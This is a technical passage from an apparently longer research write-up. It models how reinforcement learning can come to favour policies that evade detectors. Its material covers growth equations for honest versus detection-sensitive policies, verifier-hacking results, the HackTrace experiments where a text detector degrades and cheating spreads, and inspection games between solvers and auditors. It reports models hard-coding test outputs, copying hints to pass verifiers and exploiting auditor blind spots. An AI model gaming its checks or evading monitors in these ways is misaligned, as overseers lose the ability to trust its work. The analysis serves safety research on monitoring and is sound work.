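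Rewarding a behaviour makes it more common in later attempts, which leaves fewer attempts for other behaviours. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics". The solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first, and therefore on its habits from earlier training. An off-policy method such as DPO avoids this dependence because its examples are fixed in advance.

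### A growth model

The simplest way to add time to the three-policy comparison is to let each policy's share of attempts grow with its advantage over the average:

growth rate of a share = η × (policy's reward − average reward)

Here η is the speed of learning. Biologists use the same equation, the replicator equation, for competing strategies in a population. When two policies are compared, the average cancels, so their log odds change at a steady rate of η times the difference in their rewards. A detection-sensitive policy with perfect foresight leads the honest one by (1 − *d*)*g* per episode, and it draws level after

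*T*\* = ln(prior odds) / [η(1 − *d*)*g*]

This matches the Bayesian version in the previous section, with training steps in place of episodes. The growth model also describes the run before that point. In the running example with *d* = 0.9 and η = 0.1, we start with 50% of the weight on the honest policy, 49.95% on the indiscriminate one and 0.05% on the detection-sensitive one.

| Step | Honest | Indiscriminate | Detection-sensitive | Episodes flagged |
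|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.95% | 0.05% | 45% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 360 | 96.5% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 691 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 0% | 95.7% | 0% |

The penalties have nearly all of their effect in the first 50 steps. The honest share then peaks and starts to fall while the flags stay at zero. Stopping at step 50 or step 360 would almost certainly give a developer an honest model, but stopping at step 1,000 almost certainly wouldn't.

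The overtaking time responds very differently to its two inputs.

| Prior odds for honesty | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 92 steps | 461 steps | 4,605 steps |
| 1,000 to 1 | 138 steps | 691 steps | 6,908 steps |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 276 steps | 1,382 steps | 13,816 steps |

Making the detection-sensitive policy a thousand times rarer, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, only doubles the wait. Cutting the detector's misses tenfold makes it ten times longer, and halving *g* doubles it. (The dependence on *g* is weaker under GRPO because it normalizes scores.)

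### When the leader also grows faster

The replicator equation lets a rare policy grow as fast as a common one with the same advantage. Plain gradient ascent is less generous. If a model stores one adjustable score per policy and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax formula, gradient ascent changes each score at a rate of

η × share × (policy's reward − average reward)

The extra factor is the share itself, because a policy that the model rarely samples rarely gets reinforced. With only the honest and detection-sensitive policies in play, the overtaking time is then roughly

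1 / [2η(1 − *d*)*g* × starting share]

At *d* = 0.9 and a starting share of 1 in 1,000, that comes to about 51,000 steps instead of 691. The number of steps now grows in proportion to the initial rarity instead of its logarithm.

The indiscriminate policy puts the rare detection-sensitive policy at a further disadvantage. While indiscriminate behaviour keeps the average reward below zero, every better policy gains, but the honest policy gains far more because it has the larger share. If honest and indiscriminate behaviour start out equally common, the odds of detection-sensitive against honest behaviour drop about tenfold by the time the indiscriminate share has fallen to 1%. Early penalties therefore give honesty a lead that does not appear in the replicator equation.

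Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study this kind of growth in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic verifier gives each response a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. They hold the verifier fixed, assume that it never rejects a correct response, and follow the exact gradient without sampling noise. Every response is correct, a hack (wrong but accepted) or rejected. The share of responses accepted, *p*, equals the average reward. A fraction *q* of accepted responses are hacks, so the correct share of all responses is *p*(1 − *q*).

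Reward rises while correctness falls at any moment when

*p* × (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*)

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks make up more of the accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained as more responses pass. If *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.51 while *q* rises from 0.20 to 0.22, the loss is about 0.010 and the gain about 0.008. The correct share therefore falls from 0.400 to 0.398 even though the reward curve rises.

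In Moya and colleagues' analysis, the hacked share *q* grows when two terms, "hack bias" and "correctness-to-hack leakage", add up to more than zero. For each group of responses, they define the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises the group's probability fastest. Hack bias is *q* times the squared distance between the directions for hacks and for correct responses. It can't be negative, and it strengthens as hacks become more common, because hacks then contribute more of the reward signal. Correctness-to-hack leakage is positive when the step that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. Negative leakage opposes the bias.

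In the softmax example with one response of each kind, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2*q*, so hacks gain ground only once they make up more than half of the accepted responses. Below one half, they lose ground to correct responses that earn the same reward. Under this kind of growth, equal rewards therefore amplify whichever policy is already ahead, rather than leaving the prior odds unchanged.

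Shared parameters can move the tipping point a long way. In simulated one-step decision tasks by Moya and colleagues, correctness fell throughout training when *q* started at 0.5. When *q* started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and at 0.1 both reward and correctness improved. The softmax example would have predicted recovery at 0.3.

They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a digit-replacement task in which the verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt contains a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying it is a hack. They first trained the model on a mix of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, so the model probably learned to hack because copying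 the hint always succeeds, while an honest attempt sometimes gets a digit wrong.

The training log can't show whether accepted responses are correct or hacks. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two hypothetical runs with the same random choices and the same verifier. Every accepted response is correct in one run, while some are hacks in the other. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the two runs take identical steps and leave identical records. A monitor that reads only those records can't tell the runs apart, but one that also has knowledge of the task from outside the log can.

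Their remedy audits accepted responses to find out whether they were correct. It then lowers the probability of the hacks it found, after removing the part of the update that would change the overall acceptance rate. Because the acceptance rate stays the same, the probability taken from hacks goes to correct responses. If the audits cover every hack the policy produces and the push against hacks stays strong enough, the hacked share decays exponentially towards a floor set by the remaining pressure to hack. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

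### Motives that learn at different speeds

So far, each policy has had a fixed reward. *Physics of RL* writes the selection principle of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* as equations in which behaviours also improve with practice. It compares reward-seeking, where a model habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning across many training environments, with a collection of local skills, each useful in one environment.

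Each attempt either is reward-seeking or uses the local skill. Let *p* now be the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking, and let *s*ᵣ and *s*ₗ be the average rewards of reward-seeking and of the local skill. The model's average reward is then *ps*ᵣ + (1 − *p*)*s*ₗ. Gradient ascent raises *p* when *s*ᵣ exceeds *s*ₗ, and it also improves each way of working in proportion to how often the model uses it. Each quantity has its own "learnability", which is how fast it improves.

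The outcome depends on whether reward-seeking spreads before the local skill catches up. Suppose reward-seeking appears in 1 attempt in 1,000 and earns 0.9, while the local skill initially earns 0.1 but gets nearly all the practice. The local skill can then reach 0.9 before reward-seeking has had much chance to spread. Solving the equations with these invented values shows that reward-seeking takes over only if the inclination to use it is learned roughly 100 times as fast as the local skill. If reward-seeking starts at 1 attempt in 100, about 10 times as fast is enough.

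More varied training can supply that factor. If a tendency to seek reward carries over fully between environments while local skills don't carry over at all, 100 environments reinforce the tendency 100 times as strongly as one does. With equal learnabilities, about 100 environments would be enough at a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, and about 1,000 at 1 in 10,000. *Physics of RL* reports similar scaling laws, in which greater diversity can offset a lower starting probability and the boundary is nearly straight on log-log axes. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments, in which transfer weakened with the distance between environments, gave the same qualitative pattern. They used rescaled distances to keep the numbers manageable, so only the slopes are meaningful, not the absolute counts.

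Awareness of a detector could spread in the same way. Skill at guessing which work a reviewer will check might carry over from coding to accounting to research, whereas the company's agent has to learn to do each job well separately. The advantage of detector awareness may also last longer than the one in the reward-seeking model, which disappears once local skills earn full marks. Honest bookkeeping can never earn the extra point for doctored accounts that nobody audits, so a gap of (1 − *d*)*g* remains.

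The toy model is simple, and its author says not to take the details too seriously. It treats attempts as either reward-seeking or not, adds up transfer between environments linearly, and assumes that local skills don't help the reward-seeker. One commenter doubted that reward-seeking would win if it relied on local skills that the trained model had to learn anyway, since it would add a drawback and no benefit. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and involves no thought about reward. The author proposes training small models to measure the skill gap, learnability and transfer directly.

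### A switch during training

In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on programming problems for long enough to see a detector fail partway through. Each training step used eight attempts at one problem. A program earned 1 point for passing the visible tests and lost 10 times the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. Another AI model judged whether each passing program had solved the problem or taken a shortcut, such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

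One detector was a simple classifier of the words in the finished files. Another, the paper's own, read the model's activations while it wrote the code. Each had eight seeds.

| Share of passing training attempts that cheated | Text-based detector | Activation detector |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 21–120 | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Steps 121–240 | 46% | 1.5% |

The text-based detector stayed fixed throughout, but its AUC on the model's own passing attempts fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. An AUC of 0.96 means a cheating program gets a higher score than an honest one 96% of the time, and 0.5 is chance. At 0.14, the detector usually rated honest programs as more suspicious than cheating ones. It scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5, so *d*′, the detection rate on the misbehaviour the model actually committed, was about 1.5%. The activation detector, which played no part in those runs, flagged 96% of the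 same shortcuts.

In the growth model, a rise in the cheating share from 5.6% to 46% multiplies the odds of cheating by about 14. The middles of the two periods are 110 steps apart, so the odds double about every 29 steps. The real change was probably more abrupt and less uniform, because the remaining shortcuts were concentrated in a few seeds. On problems held out of training, the interval for the cheating share ran from 0.5% to 47.6%. The paper also reports 344 shortcuts and 1,233 honest passes for steps 121–240, which would make the share 22% rather than 46%. The 46% may be an average over seeds, which would give extra weight to runs with few passes.

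The detector weakened before the cheating spread. Over steps 61–120, its AUC on the model's passing attempts was already down to 0.68 across 17 seeds, while cheating on held-out problems averaged 4.7% over steps 20–120. A developer who checked only the cheating rate at step 120 would have missed the problem, but might have caught it by retesting the detector on newly labelled attempts.

The starting model was already inclined to cheat because its instructions told it that a program which recognised the example inputs would count as success. It took shortcuts in about 22% of attempts with that permission, and in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts without it. Training with no penalty brought cheating to between 82% and 91% of passes. A model less inclined to cheat would probably have switched later or not at all.

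Longer training could also reverse a bad early result. The table shows the share of passing programs that cheated on held-out problems. The self-report probe reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. The runs with penalty weights of 1 and 0.5 included extra training problems whose tests no honest program could pass.

| Detector and penalty weight | Steps 20–120 | Steps 140–240 | Steps 260–360 |
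|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based, 10 | 4.7% | 19.8% | not reported |
| Activation, 1 | 29.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Self-report, 1 | 38.8% | 37.5% | 50.9% |
| Activation, 0.5 | 81.3% | 94.8% | not reported |

At a weight of 1, the activation and self-report detectors gave similar results in the first period but very different results by the end. Simple reward arithmetic predicts the final results. During the first 120 steps, cheating programs that passed had an average activation score of 0.89, so they kept 0.11 points. Honest programs that passed kept 0.99, and failures lost 0.05. If three in ten honest attempts pass, honest attempts average 0.26, which is more than cheating earns. Under the self-report probe, a cheating pass kept 0.33 while honest attempts averaged about 0.19, so cheating earned more reward.

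The arithmetic is less informative about speed, and it fails at a weight of 0.5. Cheating should increase net reward under both detectors at that weight, yet the activation detector did much worse than the self-report probe, 94.8% against 40.9% in steps 140–240. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The longer runs also had only five to eight seeds in these conditions, compared with 16 at the start.

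### A threshold in training time

If the best-scoring policy takes time to win, the earlier thresholds in *d*, *P* and *g* need the length of training as well. For a policy that misjudges a share ε of detectable cases, the overtaking time is

*T*\* = ln(prior odds) / (η[(1 − *d*)*g* − *dεP*])

The honest policy leads only until *T*\* if the bracket is positive, and permanently if it is zero or negative. With prior odds of 1,000 to 1, η = 0.1, *g* = 1 and perfect foresight, a longer run requires a higher detection rate to keep the honest policy ahead.

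| Training steps | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 120 | 42% |
| 240 | 71% |
| 360 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% |

*P* doesn't affect these figures because they assume perfect foresight. With *d* = 0.9 and ε = 4%, a penalty of 2 delays the overtaking from step 691 to about step 2,470, and a penalty of 3 prevents it. These effects hold only while ε stays at 4%. The falling accuracy of the text-based detector shows that a penalty of fixed size can be sufficient at first and later become insufficient.

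A short run can therefore look honest either because the detector is good or because the run ended before *T*\*. Under these assumptions, a run that still favours honesty after 360 steps shows only that evasion gains less than about 0.19 points per episode. A gain just below that would still be enough for evasion to overtake honesty in a run of 1,000 steps.

### When an early honest policy lasts

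The growth model assumes a constant gain, but if a cheat's advantage is that it always passes while honest attempts sometimes fail, *g* shrinks as the trained model gets better at the task. Suppose *d* = 0.9 and the gain starts at 1 and halves every 200 steps. Training then multiplies the odds of evasion by about 18 in total, however long it lasts, so a policy that starts at 1 in 1,000 reaches only about 1 in 56. This is one possible explanation for the results of Wong and colleagues, who found that hacking began later on easier problems and that doubling the length of training hardly changed how many runs hacked.

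Other runs in HackTrace also contain evidence for persistence. Jiang and colleagues continued ten seeds with the activation detector, at a weight of 10, to step 360. Cheating passes never exceeded 0.3% of held-out attempts at the reported checkpoints, and honest passes went from 24.3% at step 120 to 21.8% at step 360. A detector that used 22 simple features of the code and tests also kept working through step 240, with 1.2% of passes cheating and an AUC of 0.98. So the text-based detector's failure doesn't mean that every detector limited to the finished files will fail the same way.

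However, a low cheating rate can hide another late change, in which the model mostly stops submitting solutions. In the same ten-seed comparison, an early version of the self-report probe had no cheating passes at step 360, but honest passes had fallen from 18.5% to 2.2%. The share of attempts with an empty solution rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360. The probe had subtracted about 2 points on average from honest passing programs, twice the reward for passing, so the model did better by submitting nothing. A version trained on more complete labels kept 26.2% honest passes over steps 260–360.

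Chance also decides some outcomes. In a smaller experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on simple programming tasks with one visible test and the rest hidden, ten times without a self-report penalty and ten times with one. Without the penalty, seven runs ended in hacking, two collapsed into solving almost nothing, and one counted as honest, although it solved no problem completely. With the penalty, seven counted as honest, two hacked and one collapsed. The runs in each group had the same model, rewards and detector, so a single honest run is weak evidence of how another seed would turn out.

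## When the overseer also responds

So far the detector has stayed fixed while the policy changed. But audits cost money, and a company that checks a hundred episodes and finds nothing has a reason to check fewer next time. The inspection game, a standard model in game theory, treats the overseer as a second player with its own costs and gains.

In each episode the overseer chooses whether to audit, which lowers its payoff by *c*. An audit catches a violation with probability *d*, and each catch adds *B* to the overseer's payoff. The agent chooses whether to commit a violation, with the same gain *g* and penalty *P* as before. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own.

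Suppose *g* = 1, *P* = 2, *d* = 0.9, *c* = 0.1 and *B* = 1. If the overseer always audits, the agent does best to behave. The overseer then loses 0.1 on each audit and catches nothing, so it stops auditing. The agent now gains 1 from each violation, so it starts violating, and auditing becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing.

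1. Let *a* be the audit rate and *v* the violation rate. The overseer catches a violation with probability *ad*.
2. Violating breaks even when *ad* equals Becker's break-even rate, *g*/(*g* + *P*), so *a* = *g*/[*d*(*g* + *P*)].
3. An audit earns *vdB* − *c* on average. This is zero when *v* = *c*/(*dB*).

| Penalty | Audit rate | Violation rate | Episodes with a caught violation | Episodes with a missed violation |
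|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 11% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| 9 | 11% | 11% | 1.1% | 10% |

Raising the penalty does not change the violation rate, because *P* appears only in the formula for the audit rate. At the old audit rate, a penalty of 9 would deter the agent, but audits would then find too few violations to be worthwhile, and the overseer would audit less until the agent was again indifferent between violating and complying. A developer watching the flags would see them fall by 70%, even though missed violations had risen by a third.

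The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), and theorists now call it the paradox of penalties. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993) he got the same result from two models of police and public that were more elaborate. The result holds only if the penalty is large enough for constant auditing to deter the agent (here, above 0.11) and the benefit of an audit can outweigh the resources it uses.

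Changes on the overseer's side do lower violations. Halving the cost of an audit halves the violation rate to 5.6% and leaves the audit rate unchanged. Improving the detector from *d* = 0.9 to 0.99 helps less, lowering the violation rate only from 11.1% to 10.1%.

### A solver and an auditor trained together

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the game to two language models trained side by side. The solver answers questions and the auditor decides whether to check each answer. A misaligned answer, such as a confident guess that is wrong, brings the solver an extra Ω. A failed audit cuts its reward from *r*_A to *r*_M. The auditor earns *r*_catch for a catch, pays *r*_audit for each audit, and pays *r*_fp more if the audited answer was fine. At the mixed equilibrium,

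share of aligned answers = (*r*_catch − *r*_audit) / (*r*_catch + *r*_fp)

audit rate = Ω / (*r*_A − *r*_M)

Their solver keeps its gain when caught, as Becker's offender does, so Ω is *g* and *r*_A − *r*_M is *g* + *P*. With *r*_fp = 0 and an audit that never fails, this gives the formulas above. The solver's penalty again affects only the audit rate, which Agarwal and colleagues present as a known result. The new term is the auditor's penalty for false alarms. With a catch worth 1 and an audit cost of 0.1, a penalty of 0.3 for each false alarm raises the share of misaligned answers from 10% to 31%.

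A user wants aligned answers and no audits, but that combination isn't an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, lets both models train on it for a while, scores the result, and becomes more likely to pick sets that have scored well recently.

They tested this on programming problems, starting both models from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The solver writes a program or declines. The auditor writes one test that should fail if the program has a bug, or declines. The violation is submitting a wrong program instead of declining. The table gives wrong programs as a share of all answers to held-out problems.

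| Training | Wrong programs at the end |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% (61.9% at the start) |
| Solver and auditor, one fixed set of default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

On 400 newer contest problems the rate was 57%, compared with 84% under the fixed 0-or-1 rewards. Much of the improvement came from declining to answer, and the solver solved fewer of those problems overall. It tended to decline problems it was more likely to get wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the held-out problems it had declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% across all the problems. The researchers ran each condition only once.

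The run with default rewards appears to show the paradox. By round 46 of 80, the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of programs. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common, so auditing was no longer worthwhile. This explanation fits poorly with the run's score on held-out problems at that point, which was −0.166 on a scale where a correct program counts 1 and an uncaught wrong one −1. Wrong programs must therefore have outnumbered correct ones on those problems, though the solver may have done better on the training problems. Auditing is worthwhile only if *vdB* exceeds *c*, so a low *d* would explain the auditor's behavior as well as a low *v* would. An auditor that rarely finds the bug, and loses 2 points for an invalid test, does better to decline even when most programs are wrong. Once the auditor stopped testing, an uncaught wrong program earned the solver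 0.1, the same as declining, so the solver lost nothing by guessing.

No experiment varied only the solver's penalty, so none tests the paradox. Unlike most overseers, the controller could also penalize the solver for wrong programs that the auditor had missed. Two of its eight reward sets did this, which was possible only because the researchers ran the real tests on every program. The improvement is good evidence that adjusting rewards can reduce guessing, but much weaker evidence about training where nobody knows what the auditor missed.

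### How people play the game

Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts, including Heiko Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009). Rauhut and Junker report the rates from two experiments with 196 people in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009). Half the participants could steal 5 points from one another, and each theft took 10 points from the victim. The other half could spend 5 points to inspect someone and earn 10 for catching a thief. The fine was 6 points in half of the thirty rounds and 25 in the rest. The first experiment began with the low fine and the second with the high one. The ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

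| | Predicted | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, fine of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, fine of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, fine of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, fine of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The heavier fine reduced inspections, as the game predicts, but by far less than predicted. It also reduced theft, which makes sense because theft becomes a losing choice if inspectors keep inspecting after the fine rises. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015), a later experiment with 200 people, raised the inspectors' rewards instead. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspections also rose, which the theory doesn't predict.

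Rauhut and Junker also simulated players who act on the average of what they have seen so far. Without random error, these players' average rates matched the equilibrium. With random error, fines deterred theft, and the simulation came closest to the human data when error made up about half of each decision. They concluded that punishment deters people because they are imperfect strategists.

### Committing to an audit rule

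The paradox depends on the overseer auditing less as soon as audits stop being worthwhile. Suppose the developer fixes the audit rate before training and keeps to it. With *P* = 2, any rate above 37% makes violations lose reward on average. An agent that responds to its incentives then stops violating, so the violation rate falls from 11% to zero at an audit cost of about 0.037 per episode, the same as at the equilibrium. Raising *P* to 9 lowers the required rate to just over 11% and the cost to about 0.011.

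*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies this kind of commitment. In its example, a hospital chooses how often to audit each kind of patient record for improper access and how harshly to punish violations, and the employee responds to that policy. Blocki and colleagues say that committing gives the hospital a better payoff than any equilibrium without commitment. In their model, harsh punishment also lowers the hospital's payoff, on the grounds that a fearful workplace is less productive, so the harshest punishment needn't be the best.

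Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume more pessimistically that the people being audited settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. Even so, they prove that raising penalties or making audits cheaper can only help the auditor and society as a whole. In one of their examples, some applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and others for 2, and anyone caught by an audit falsely claiming the larger payment is fined 4. If the auditor checks a share *p* of the larger claims, a false one earns 2 − 4*p* on average and a true claim to the smaller payment earns 1. Checking slightly more than a quarter of the larger claims is therefore enough to deter false ones. With a fine of 8, checking slightly more than an eighth is enough.

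At a rate of exactly a quarter, the applicants are indifferent between lying and honesty, and in the model they lie. There is therefore no best rate, because any rate above a quarter can be improved by moving it closer to a quarter. A developer has the same reason to leave a margin, and a stronger one, since nobody knows *g* or *d* precisely.

Keeping the commitment is the difficult part, because once the model is honest, every audit costs 0.1 and finds nothing, which may lead whoever controls the budget to cut them. In a training run, the developer can write a fixed audit rate into the code, which is easier than holding a police force to one. If the auditor is itself a learning system, its rewards have to give it a reason to keep auditing. One remedy in the economic literature that Agarwal and colleagues review is to test the inspector occasionally with planted violations. In the running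 example, planting violations in slightly more than one episode in nine would make auditing worthwhile for the auditor even if the model never misbehaved, provided that the auditor can't recognize the planted cases.

### Where training departs from the game

The agent in the inspection game works out its best response to the overseer, whereas gradient descent only makes behaviour that has scored well more likely. At the equilibrium audit rate, violating and behaving earn the same, so training neither moves the model towards a violation rate of 11% nor holds it there. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this equilibrium is not in general stable under learning, and that two systems learning against each other can cycle. In Rauhut and Junker's simulations without random error, theft and inspection swung widely around the predicted rates. In that case, 11% is at best a long-run average, and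 the deployed model's violation rate depends on where in the cycle training ended.

Training may also respond too slowly for the paradox to appear. Suppose heavy auditing early in a run reduces violations to 1 in 10,000, and the overseer then stops auditing. A strategic agent would start violating immediately. In the growth model of the previous section, with a learning speed of 0.1 and a gain of 1, violations would take about 92 steps to become as common as honest behaviour. In the version where a rarely sampled policy also learns more slowly, they would take about 50,000 steps, so the overseer could stop auditing for the rest of the run without violations becoming common.

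The more serious difference concerns *d*, because the game assumes that an audit has a 90% chance of catching a violation whatever the agent does. An agent with a detection-sensitive policy may know which violations an audit would miss. Suppose audits would always catch a violation in 90% of episodes and never in the other 10%, and that the agent can tell the two apart but the overseer can't. The agent then violates in all of the 10% where audits never catch it. In the rest, the game is the same except that detection is certain, so detectable violations settle at *c*/*B*, or another 10% of all episodes.

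| | Audit rate, *P* = 2 | Audit rate, *P* = 9 | Violations if the overseer responds | Violations if the overseer commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits miss violations at random | 37% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Agent knows what an audit would miss | 33% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

When the overseer responds, foresight nearly doubles the violation rate. When the overseer instead commits to an audit rate just above those in the table, foresight leaves a remainder of 10% that no penalty or number of audits can remove. This remainder is the advantage (1 − *d*)*g* from the fixed-detector model. It persists because randomizing which episodes to audit doesn't change what the auditor fails to understand.

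### Retraining the detector on its misses

The remaining option is to improve the auditor's ability to recognize violations by training it on ones it missed. The first obstacle is finding them, since the auditor did not flag them. Agarwal and colleagues propose, but do not test, a protocol for this. An auditor that is cheap to run screens every answer and sends the ones it flags to a more expensive judge. The judge also reviews a random share ρ of the unflagged answers, which the developer draws only after the answers and the auditor's decisions are fixed.

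Random review by a judge makes violations risky again, even for a policy that can predict the auditor perfectly. Suppose the auditor always misses one kind of violation, and the judge recognizes it 90% of the time. The policy can't predict which cases will be reviewed, so the violation is no longer worthwhile when 0.9ρ exceeds *g*/(*g* + *P*), where ρ is the review rate. For *g* = 1, the review rate has to be above 37% at a penalty of 2, 11% at a penalty of 9 and 1.1% at a penalty of 99. Heavy penalties are therefore useful again once some of the detection is random. Wrong verdicts on honest work would raise all three rates. If the judge also always misses this kind of violation, no review rate is high enough.

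Whether retraining the detector prevents evasion depends on whether what the policy learns from one blind spot carries over to the next. In the growth model's example with *d* = 0.9, evasion overtakes honesty after 691 steps. Suppose the developer closes the current blind spot every 300 steps and a new one of the same size remains open. In 300 steps the odds of evasion grow by a factor of 20, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 50. If each trick is a separate habit, the updated detector penalizes the old one and the next starts again from 1 in 1,000, so the odds never rise above about 1 in 50. If the model is instead learning a general skill of predicting detectors, its progress carries over. By step 900, after three blind spots, retraining would have changed only the form of evasion, which would be about eight times as likely as honesty.

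Agarwal and colleagues updated their auditor after every round of solver training, then paired eight saved versions of each model to check whether the results depended on which versions were matched. The final solver scored 0.213 with the final auditor and 0.286 with the auditor from round 22. Averaged over all the solvers, scores rose from 0.043 with the untrained auditor to 0.197 with the round-22 auditor, then stayed roughly level. There is little sign that solvers did worse with older auditors, as they should have if they had learned to evade each auditor in turn. But the score mixes correct programs, declined problems and caught errors. The solver also gained little by fooling the auditor, because it earned full reward only for programs that passed the real tests.
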